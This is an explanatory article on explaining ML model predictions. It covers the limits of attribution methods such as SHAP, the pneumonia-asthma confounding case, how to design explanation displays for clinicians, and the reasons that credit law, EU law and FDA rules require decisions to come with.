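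In Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, however, Christoph Molnar reports that different methods have usually given him a coherent picture of a model, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. His examples include a model's overall ranking and average effects. Methods may well agree about those and still disagree about the ranking for a single patient, which is what the user of a decision-support system sees.

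### The impossibility theorems

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure alone. The average risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%. Any method whose scores add up to the difference must give blood pressure a score of +20 points. The score is the same whether risk rises, falls or stays level as blood pressure increases around the patient's current reading, so the physician cannot tell from it what would happen if the blood pressure changed slightly.

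Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, which is Shapley's efficiency condition: the scores add up to the output's departure from the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, each of one input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.

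SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also requires the input to take many possible values, the baseline to include values outside the neighborhood of interest, and the possible models to be flexible enough to bend in a few places. Neural networks normally meet the last condition.

The proof works for any case, any input and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that input, such as rising or falling. It constructs one model for each response, and the input gets exactly the same score in both. This is possible because the score also depends on how a model behaves far from the case, and that behavior can be chosen to make the scores match.

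Anyone who sees only the score therefore has no basis for choosing between the two. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behavior when it is present, and its specificity is the chance that it reports no behavior when there is none. If the test relies only on the score and must work for every model in the class, its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1, so the test does no better than a coin toss.

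This is a worst-case result. The scores may still be calculated correctly, and for a linear model they correctly identify how the output responds. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how the methods perform on average. For a simple family of curved models with one input, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For sampled cases, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether the input's score could predict whether raising the input would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. On the tables, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably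 because they examine the model's behavior near the case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

These tasks concern the effects of small changes, which Shapley values were not designed to predict, though people do use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival result. But an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the result, as input A does in the two-input system.

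To fix this, they propose changing the input and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, catching more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The estimate assumes that the output cannot change faster than the inputs, and it counts a model as sensitive if a 5% change in the inputs can move its output by more than 1%. Most users have a much narrower question. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a certain balance would raise their score needs only one extra run.

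Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change smoothly from case to case can give people the wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the best change to make may suddenly reverse. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input can fail even on very simple functions if even one group of inputs is correlated. Scoring the group as a whole avoids that failure, which supports treating repeated tests as one finding.

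### Influence on the system and cause in the world

A ranking can pass every test and still lead to a dangerous decision if users assume that an input that influences the prediction also affects the patient. The best-known example is a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and revisits its data.

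The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, 86% of the time a network gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have withheld the care that made their risk low.

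A faithful ranking for one of these patients would list asthma as lowering the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the record would raise the prediction, just as the ranking implies. But the model predicts the patient's risk of death given the care such patients have received, while the physician wants to know the risk if the patient is sent home. None of the five tests of faithfulness can detect this difference, because they examine only the system.

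The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight on asthma directly.

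In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so an expert can inspect and edit each part. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried on this dataset, but it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could remove that part or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected a similar explanation and wanted to investigate before changing those parts.

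Recording habits can have the same effect as treatment. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function. Doctors probably did not order the test for patients who looked well, and skipping it did not itself lower their risk.

An auditor can look for such problems by reviewing the main inputs with a clinician and checking whether each one moves the prediction in the expected direction. If one does not, they ask what treatment or recording practice could have produced the pattern. Even when the direction is plausible, it does not prove that the input causes the outcome. Estimating a treatment's effect requires a trial or a careful analysis of how doctors chose who received it. A faithful ranking still helps, because it shows the clinician that the model has counted asthma in the patient's favor. If the software had adjusted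 the ranking to match medical opinion, it would have hidden the problem.

Whether the pattern needs correcting depends on the decision the model informs. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited pneumonia model works well for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the usual care. But it needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

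## Deciding what to show the user

A faithful ranking may contain dozens of scores, too many for a clinician to read while a patient waits. The developer has to choose which scores to show and how to describe them, and a poor choice can mislead the user even if every score is correct.

### How many findings to show

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) gives a rough idea of how many findings people consider. In the experiment, 375 people judged from 20 personal characteristics how likely someone was to earn more than the median income. When they later described how they had decided, people without AI help mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, and the groups with help averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. They may have used more than they mentioned, but most people probably won't weigh a list of 20.

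The simplest solution is to show a fixed number of inputs. Rago and colleagues tested cancer-risk displays that showed six of 15 inputs, and Rahman and colleagues presented clinicians with an intensive-care prototype that showed three. A fixed number keeps the display the same size, so users learn where to look.

Showing only the top few findings works badly when the evidence is spread over many. Suppose a patient's risk is 45%, compared with an average of 10%. The top three findings add 6, 5 and 4 percentage points, and 17 others add 20 points in total. A physician who sees only the top three will think the conclusion depends on those three, but they account for less than half of the increase. A last line reading "17 other findings: +20" corrects this, and Prescience's display had such a line. If some of the omitted findings raise the risk and others lower it, the line should give both totals,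 because +12 and −12 would otherwise appear as zero.

To find out whether the number is too small, the developer can run the display on a few hundred past cases and count how often the last line is larger than the first.

### Where to set the threshold

The program can show every finding whose influence passes a threshold, rather than a fixed number of findings, so the length of the list varies with the case. If the threshold is badly placed, two nearly identical patients may get lists of very different lengths. The threshold should depend on what the user has to decide. British guidelines recommend referring patients whose risk of cancer is 3% or more. For the patient in Rago and colleagues' example, whose risk was 31.9%, body mass index changed the estimate by 2.2 points, which could not affect the referral. For a patient at 4%, a finding that added two points would be the reason for the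 referral. A sensible rule is to show any finding whose removal would change the advice, and to show others only if their influence is large.

A threshold based on a share of the total change fails when strong findings cancel out, as they did for the trauma patient in Kyrimi and colleagues' example. The program can instead add up the sizes of all the influences, ignoring their direction, and set the threshold as a share of that sum. For the example patient, with the two tests grouped, the Shapley values are +39.9, +24.2 and −16.9 points. Their sizes add up to 81, so a 10% threshold would be about 8 points and all three findings would pass.

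The system can still show findings that fall below the threshold. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step scale that runs from "decisive" evidence against a conclusion to "decisive" evidence for it, with "not significant" in the middle. A line marked "not significant" shows the user that the system evaluated the finding, which they couldn't tell if the line were missing. Since these lines take up space, designers can put them behind a button.

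### Whether to group overlapping findings

An explanation can be shortened by leaving findings out or by combining them into larger units, according to *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, which concerns a model that predicts deaths in children's intensive care. Combining is better when several findings repeat the same information. For example, one model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube uses hourly readings of ten variables. Its most influential input overall is the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving now, and earlier readings of the same variable rank a little lower. A clinician would see these readings as one trend, so the display can show them as one, with a score calculated by removing all of them at once, as with the example patient's two tests.

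Grouping can hide a conflict. If a line called "circulation" combines a blood pressure that raises the risk by 12 points with a heart rate that lowers it by 12, the line shows zero and the user doesn't see that the two had large, opposite effects. A developer can look for groups whose total is much closer to zero than their members' scores, and split them. If users open a group almost every time it appears, its name is probably too vague.

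### How to show evidence against the conclusion

The evidence balance sheet listed opposing evidence in its own column, and there is some reason to think users benefit from seeing it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

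A list of findings sorted only by the size of their contribution can leave out evidence against the conclusion. If five findings support a diagnosis with 6 to 9 points each and one opposes it with 5, a list of the top five shows only supporting evidence. The display should reserve a line for the strongest opposing finding, or state that none passed the threshold.

The words "for" and "against" can also confuse people. When the system concludes that a patient's risk is low, a finding that lowers the risk is evidence *for* the conclusion, so a user may read the columns the wrong way round. "Raises the risk" and "lowers the risk" mean the same thing whatever the conclusion. Color alone is not enough to show direction either. Some of the charts in Rago and colleagues' study used red for findings that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it, but many color-blind people cannot tell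 red from green. Bars that point in opposite directions show the difference without relying on color.

A quick way to test the display is to ask a few users for the strongest reason to doubt the conclusion. The display has failed if they name a finding that supports the conclusion.

### Which baseline to name

Rago and colleagues' displays showed the baseline beside each of the patient's values, such as an age of 40 beside the patient's 65, with a short note on how to read the percentages. They tested the displays on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Among the public participants, 72% correctly named the most influential finding in at least three of four displays, as did 86% of the students.

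Far fewer understood what the percentages measured. When participants had to pick the correct description from four, the public did about as well as guessing. The students beat guessing only for leave-one-out influence, where they chose correctly about 39% of the time. One wrong description was that a percentage is the finding's portion of the predicted risk, which is a natural way to read a bar chart. Naming the baseline is therefore necessary, but users may still misunderstand the comparison.

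The developer also has to choose a baseline that suits the user. If the baseline is a healthy 40-year-old, a family doctor with mostly elderly patients would see age near the top of almost every list and learn little from it. A baseline of the patient's own age would leave more room on the list for symptoms. An auditor who wants to know how heavily the system relies on age needs the 40-year-old baseline.

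In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease asked for normal ranges on a SHAP chart. These would help, but the program usually uses a different baseline. Suppose a healthy adult takes up to 20 breaths a minute, the average intensive care patient takes 24, and this patient takes 22. The chart would mark this rate as too high compared with the normal range, but it may lower the predicted risk compared with the average patient. If clinicians keep asking why an abnormal value counts in a patient's favor, the display probably needs to label the two comparisons separately.

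### Words, numbers or charts

Rago and colleagues also compared formats. Every participant saw SHAP values as a bar chart. Half of them also saw leave-one-out influence as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| Format | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Leave-one-out chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
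| Leave-one-out text | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The researchers had expected people to find leave-one-out influence easier to understand than SHAP because it is simpler. Both groups, however, rated only the text as clearly easier than the SHAP chart. The public also rated the text as easier than the leave-one-out chart, which contained the same numbers, so the format must have made the difference. The students rated these two about equally.

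The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the leave-one-out chart more than the SHAP chart. The researchers did not test SHAP values as text, because they doubted that a short sentence could describe them fairly. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of format from the effect of content.

Kornowicz found in a pretest that people did not understand bar charts of evidence well, and added a written description below them. The heart clinicians praised the bars and colors for giving a quick overview, but one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A chart suits someone who reads many cases a day and has learned what the bars mean, while text is safer for a patient who will see only one explanation.

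The text has to be worded carefully. One sentence in Rago and colleagues' study stated that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". The risk rose by 30.8 percentage points, from 1.1% to 31.9%, making it almost 29 times as high, but a reader could think it rose by about a third, from 24.4% to 31.9%. The three decimal places also suggest a precision that no cancer prediction has. A clearer sentence would be: "Without difficulty swallowing, and with everything else the same, the estimate would be 1% instead of 32%."

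The same wording works for the example patient. The screen would give the estimate as 57%, compared with 10% for the average patient at the clinic, and then list:

| Finding | Effect | Estimate if this were unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test (two results from one sample) | Raises the risk | 13% |
| Symptom present | Raises the risk | 25% |
| Young age | Lowers the risk | 80% |

Each line describes something the user can imagine, and the two test results appear on one line. This wording is correct only for leave-one-out influence. A developer who wants bars that add up to the difference between 10% and 57% should use Shapley values and describe each one as a share of that difference. Verbal labels such as "strong" save space, but each one needs a narrow, published range.

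The display can also let users test the effect of removing an input. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes an advice program that shows a ranked panel of sources and lets users exclude one, then run the program again to see whether the recommendation changes. This should explain "influence" more clearly than a caption would, but the evaluation is weak. All 50 participants worked in or studied computing or related fields, and they answered a single thumbs-up question about whether the ranking had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Participants who understood the ranking and therefore trusted the recommendation *less* had no way to report that.

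### Adding a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether clinicians respond better when SHAP values come with a medical explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. Each used three versions of a decision-support system, with six invented cases per version, and the order of the versions varied between participants. One version gave only the result, another gave the result and SHAP values, and the third gave the result, SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

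The clinicians made a decision before and after seeing the advice. Acceptance is how far they moved towards it, from 0 for no change to 1 for adopting it fully. Someone who first ordered two units of blood, was advised to order four and settled on three would score 0.5. The average scores were approximately:

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
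| Acceptance (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

The extra material did not make the system seem more complicated to clinicians, who rated all three versions at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 for unnecessary complexity.

Trust, satisfaction and usability scores measure clinicians' attitudes, while acceptance measures what they did. High acceptance is good only if the advice was right, because a persuasive explanation could lead clinicians to accept bad advice just as often. Attitudes and actions also did not always change together. In surgical departments, trust rose from 25 to 31, but the rise in acceptance from 0.48 to 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

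The last version also added medical reasons as well as putting the explanation into words. Clinicians may have liked the reasons, the sentences, or simply having more information. To tell these apart, a developer would need a version that put the SHAP values into plain sentences without any medical reasons. If the reasons are what matters, someone must also check that they fit what the model did in each case.

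### Showing changes over time

In intensive care, a rising heart rate can mean something different from a steady one, but a standard SHAP chart does not show the trend. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade-press report on a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, describes three displays designed to show it. The displays explain a model that uses ten hourly variables to estimate the chance that a patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. One is a force plot, which shows which findings raise or lower the prediction from a baseline. The others are a bar chart of each variable's importance over time and a heat map that combines the readings with their influence.

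The researchers surveyed 206 clinicians online:

| Display | Preferred by | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

The clinicians preferred the heat map, although it was the display they understood least. They also rated it highest for usefulness and ease of use, apparently because they did not have to combine the readings and their influences in their heads. They had seen the displays only briefly, and practice might improve their understanding of the heat map. Until someone tests that, a team that chooses the heat map because clinicians like it would be accepting about one wrong answer in four, compared with one in twelve for the force plot. Developers testing displays should therefore include questions with right and wrong answers as well as asking which display people prefer.

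### Whether to recommend anything

All these displays explain a conclusion that the system has already given. Miller proposes an alternative, called evaluative AI, in which the system doesn't recommend a conclusion. It would narrow the options to the plausible ones, let the user choose which to examine, and show the evidence for and against each.

Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of color as evidence against it. The physician can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which calculates weights of evidence from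 features of the image.

The argument for helping users test several options instead of recommending one is that a recommendation draws attention to a single option, which the usual explanation then justifies. Miller argues that experts think of a few likely options and test each against the evidence, so a system that helps with the testing suits them better and leaves them in control.

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group's probability estimates were slightly but significantly more accurate than those of the other two. All the groups took about 18 minutes. When the model was wrong, the third group agreed with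 it in 53% of cases, compared with 74% for the first group. But the third group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right (24% of cases, compared with 18%).

The model was wrong about half the houses by design, and this favors any display that makes people rely on it less. If these rates stayed the same, the group that saw predictions would give more correct answers once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time.

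In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence for all three prices used it more often than the other groups, and noticed when two prices were almost equally well supported. But for one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone chose that price. Hiding the recommendation does not protect users from a model that is wrong, because they can usually work out from the evidence which price it would recommend.

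The main objection is that users have to do more work, because they must choose what to examine and then weigh it. Miller concedes that the design will probably not reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. In Kornowicz's experiment, one group saw no recommendation but could press buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income. Their estimates were no better than the other groups'. They took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, although they did not report more mental effort. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a larger difference in time among 290 people solving word puzzles, who took 48.5 seconds without a recommendation and 28.9 with one. Accuracy was again about the same.

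Benk and Miller did find a difference in how people decided whether a set of words contained a certain theme. Participants who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people working without AI, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It may not always be harmful, since people working without AI were already reluctant to accept a theme. In medicine, requiring less evidence catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse depends on the disease.

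Two experiments suggest that most people will open the evidence when they can, but not everyone will. In Kornowicz's experiment, 63% of participants who had the buttons opened the evidence in every round, which Kornowicz describes as limited engagement. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure from a fact-checking experiment, but describes the importance of evidence as striking. Of its 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened neither document. A developer cannot count on every user opening the evidence, so anything the user must see before acting should not be behind a button.

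Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise describes it as best suited to experts in fields such as medicine and law. A dermatologist deciding whether to remove a lesion fits this description. But a nurse whose patient may stop breathing within the hour needs to see the warning first, with the two or three findings that caused it.

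## Giving the reasons that law requires

Developers can choose most of what an explanation contains, but the law sets a minimum for some decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give them the specific reasons or tell them they have a right to those reasons.

This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, and from Regulation B, which implements it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a passage from the Act's legislative history that gives a second aim, educating applicants. Those refused credit would learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently, not just that they did not meet the lender's standards.

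### Principal reasons for refusing credit

The lender must state its principal reasons, and they must be specific. Under the regulation, as quoted in a post on a bankers' website (*Reg B adverse action*), it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official commentary with the details. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

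- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender used a credit score, it may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

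The first two points in effect require the list to be faithful. The last means the lender does not have to give any justification, or even say whether the applicant's value was too high or too low.

Lending software often only advises a loan officer, so the reasons a lender must give depend on whether the refusal came from the automated score, the officer's review, or both. If the applicant failed the score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed but the officer refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the score fell in a gray band between passing and failing and the officer then refused the applicant, the notice must include reasons from both. A ranking of the score's inputs would give the wrong reasons in the second case and incomplete ones in the third. If a fact such as a past bankruptcy triggers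 an automatic refusal whatever the score, the notice must name that fact.

A lender cannot meet its duty to explain a refusal by passing on a credit bureau's list of reasons. A separate law requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries, but those factors explain the score rather than the refusal.

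These rules still applied in late 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance on them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that ticking a reason on the regulator's sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and was a principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, but the commentary contains no exception for complex models.

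An amended Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removed the "effects test" for policies that don't mention a protected group but harm it, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. None of these changes concerns the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit.

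### One applicant, two lists

Many lenders score applicants by adding up points for each factor. The commentary describes two ways to pick the principal reasons from such a score. Both measure how far the applicant's points on each factor fall below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 105 points. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use (how much of their available credit they have borrowed), 15 for the length of their credit history and 30 for their payment record. The total is 65, so the lender refuses them.

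| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | **20** |
| Length of history | 15 | 35 | **20** | 25 | 10 |
| Payment record | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Total | 65 | 110 | 45 | 107 | 42 |

The main reason for the refusal is the short credit history when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but credit use when the comparison is with those who just passed. Credit history ranks last in the second comparison because people who just passed also tend to have fairly short histories. They made up for it by using less of their available credit.

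The lender may use either list, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. With three factors, all of them fit on the notice and the choice affects only their order, but with 30 it can determine which ones the applicant hears about. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it is with people who narrowly got the loan. Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

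### When a learned model produces the score

A learned model may not award separate points for each factor, so the lender has to calculate each factor's contribution another way. Shapley values can do this, and on a simple scorecard they reproduce both lists, giving the shortfalls in the table with a minus sign. If the software fills in missing inputs independently, using values from all applicants, the applicant's Shapley values are −15 for credit use, −20 for history and −10 for payment record. If it uses only applicants who just passed, the values are −20, −10 and −12.

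When a model's inputs interact, an input has no set number of points to check its Shapley value against. The commentary does not mention Shapley values, so a lender that uses them should be ready to show that its results are substantially similar to those of one of the commentary's two comparisons.

Some technical choices could make the notice break the rule. If the software estimates missing inputs from the known ones, it can attribute influence to an input that the model does not use, so the notice would name a factor that the lender never scored. If the software explains a simpler model that imitates the real one, the reasons may be true only of the simpler model.

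The lender should also group near-duplicate inputs, such as five measures of card debt, or the main reason for the refusal might not reach the top four. The group's name has to be specific enough for the applicant to know what counted against them, such as "credit card balances" rather than "credit profile".

### Why the reasons are not advice

The applicant can't learn from either list what change would have led to approval. Barocas and colleagues point out that both methods compare the applicant with an average rather than with the decision boundary, which here is the pass mark of 105. The applicant needs 40 more points. Raising their history to the average for all applicants would add 20, as would raising their credit use score to the average for those who just passed. Either change alone would bring them only to 85. Even correcting the first two reasons on a list would bring them only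 to 100 with the first list or 97 with the second.

Suppose the scorecard gives 60 points for credit use to anyone who has borrowed less than a tenth of their limit. Paying down the applicant's cards that far would have been enough on its own, since 60 + 15 + 30 = 105. A statement like this, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, is called a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter and colleagues, defines the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the inputs as little as possible, but recommends offering several different ones in many situations.

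Barocas and colleagues explain that applicants would lose important information if lenders sent this advice in place of the principal reasons. The reasons justify the refusal, so they include factors that the applicant cannot change, whereas advice concentrates on what is easiest to change. Advice alone could therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race, and lead the applicant to believe that they could have changed the outcome. That would defeat the purpose of a notice required by an anti-discrimination law.

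Advice can also be wrong even if the lender has calculated it correctly. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that they would have qualified with $5,000 more income. They find a better-paid job, but the lender refuses them again because the model also uses length of employment, which the move has reset. If they had stayed and waited for a raise, less than $5,000 might have been enough, because their length of employment would have grown. If the lender's notice never mentioned length of employment, the applicant would have had no reason to avoid changing jobs.

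The "smallest" change also depends on how the lender compares dollars with years. Based on its data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, while another might use $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. To judge that, the lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, which most people would not want to share.

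The model may not behave as the applicant expects. It might favor people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more, so someone who waits too long could pass the favored range. A notice that lists only "length of employment" would not show whether the applicant had spent too little time in the job or too much. An applicant who wants only a cheap loan may also follow the advice and be offered one with a high interest rate. And lenders retrain their models, so a change that would have been enough in March may not be enough in September. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep.

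A lender can avoid some of these problems by giving the principal reasons first and then suggesting a change it has tested. The test would run the model with that change and any others it would cause, such as a shorter time in the current job after a move to a new one. The lender should also state the interest rate and how long the offer lasts. Letting applicants test as many changes as they like would be even more helpful, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this could eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret.

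### The EU's right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person affected by certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. But the information the firm gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The firm also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

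A court in Vienna then had to decide what information the firm had to give her. The court's expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The firm would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU about many possible requirements, including disclosure of each input's influence on the rating.

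The CJEU adopted neither list and held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK to what extent changes in her data would have led to a different result.

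A full trace of a complex model would fail this test because nobody could read it. An influence ranking is much closer to what the CJEU described, since it can show which data influenced the result and by how much. But the CJEU's example is a counterfactual, so a developer would be safer providing both a ranking and a counterfactual.

The explanation must also be faithful to the profile actually used. If the Vienna court confirms that the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain how it reached the profile that led to the refusal.

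Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company in this position must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. It also found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the Vienna court has to apply the ruling to CK's case.

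Dun & Bradstreet only calculated the assessment, and the phone company refused the contract. A firm that supplies scores to others can therefore be required to give the explanation. But the GDPR right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it generally does not help an applicant if a loan officer genuinely considered the application and treated the score as one piece of evidence.

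### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions based on an AI system's output, even when a person is involved, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Anyone seriously and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organization using the system to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

Article 86 covers only uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry body Leaseurope, confirms that judging people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so Article 86 does not cover it.

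Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems but did not postpone Article 86. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* as amended, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2, 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

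The timetable postpones the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that these systems are not formally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. It would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the article refers directly to the systems listed in the annex. The timetable also postpones the developer's duty to give its customers the information they need to interpret the system's output. A lender may therefore have to explain a decision before the law requires its supplier to help, and should write that help into the contract.

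An influence ranking covers only part of what Article 86 requires. If a loan officer saw a low score, phoned the applicant's employer and then refused the loan, the explanation has to include how much the officer relied on the score and what else determined the decision. The software does not have this information unless the officer records it.

### Whether a professional can review the basis

Under US rules on clinical software, the quality of the software's explanation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device, which can mean that the developer needs clearance before selling it. The rules do not give patients a right to an explanation.

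The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Decision-support software is *not* a device if its intended use meets four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
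3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they built it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should identify missing or unexpected values, and the FDA says it also helps to show how the software applied its logic to the case. The most relevant information should come first, with more detail available. Developers may meet the criterion in another way.

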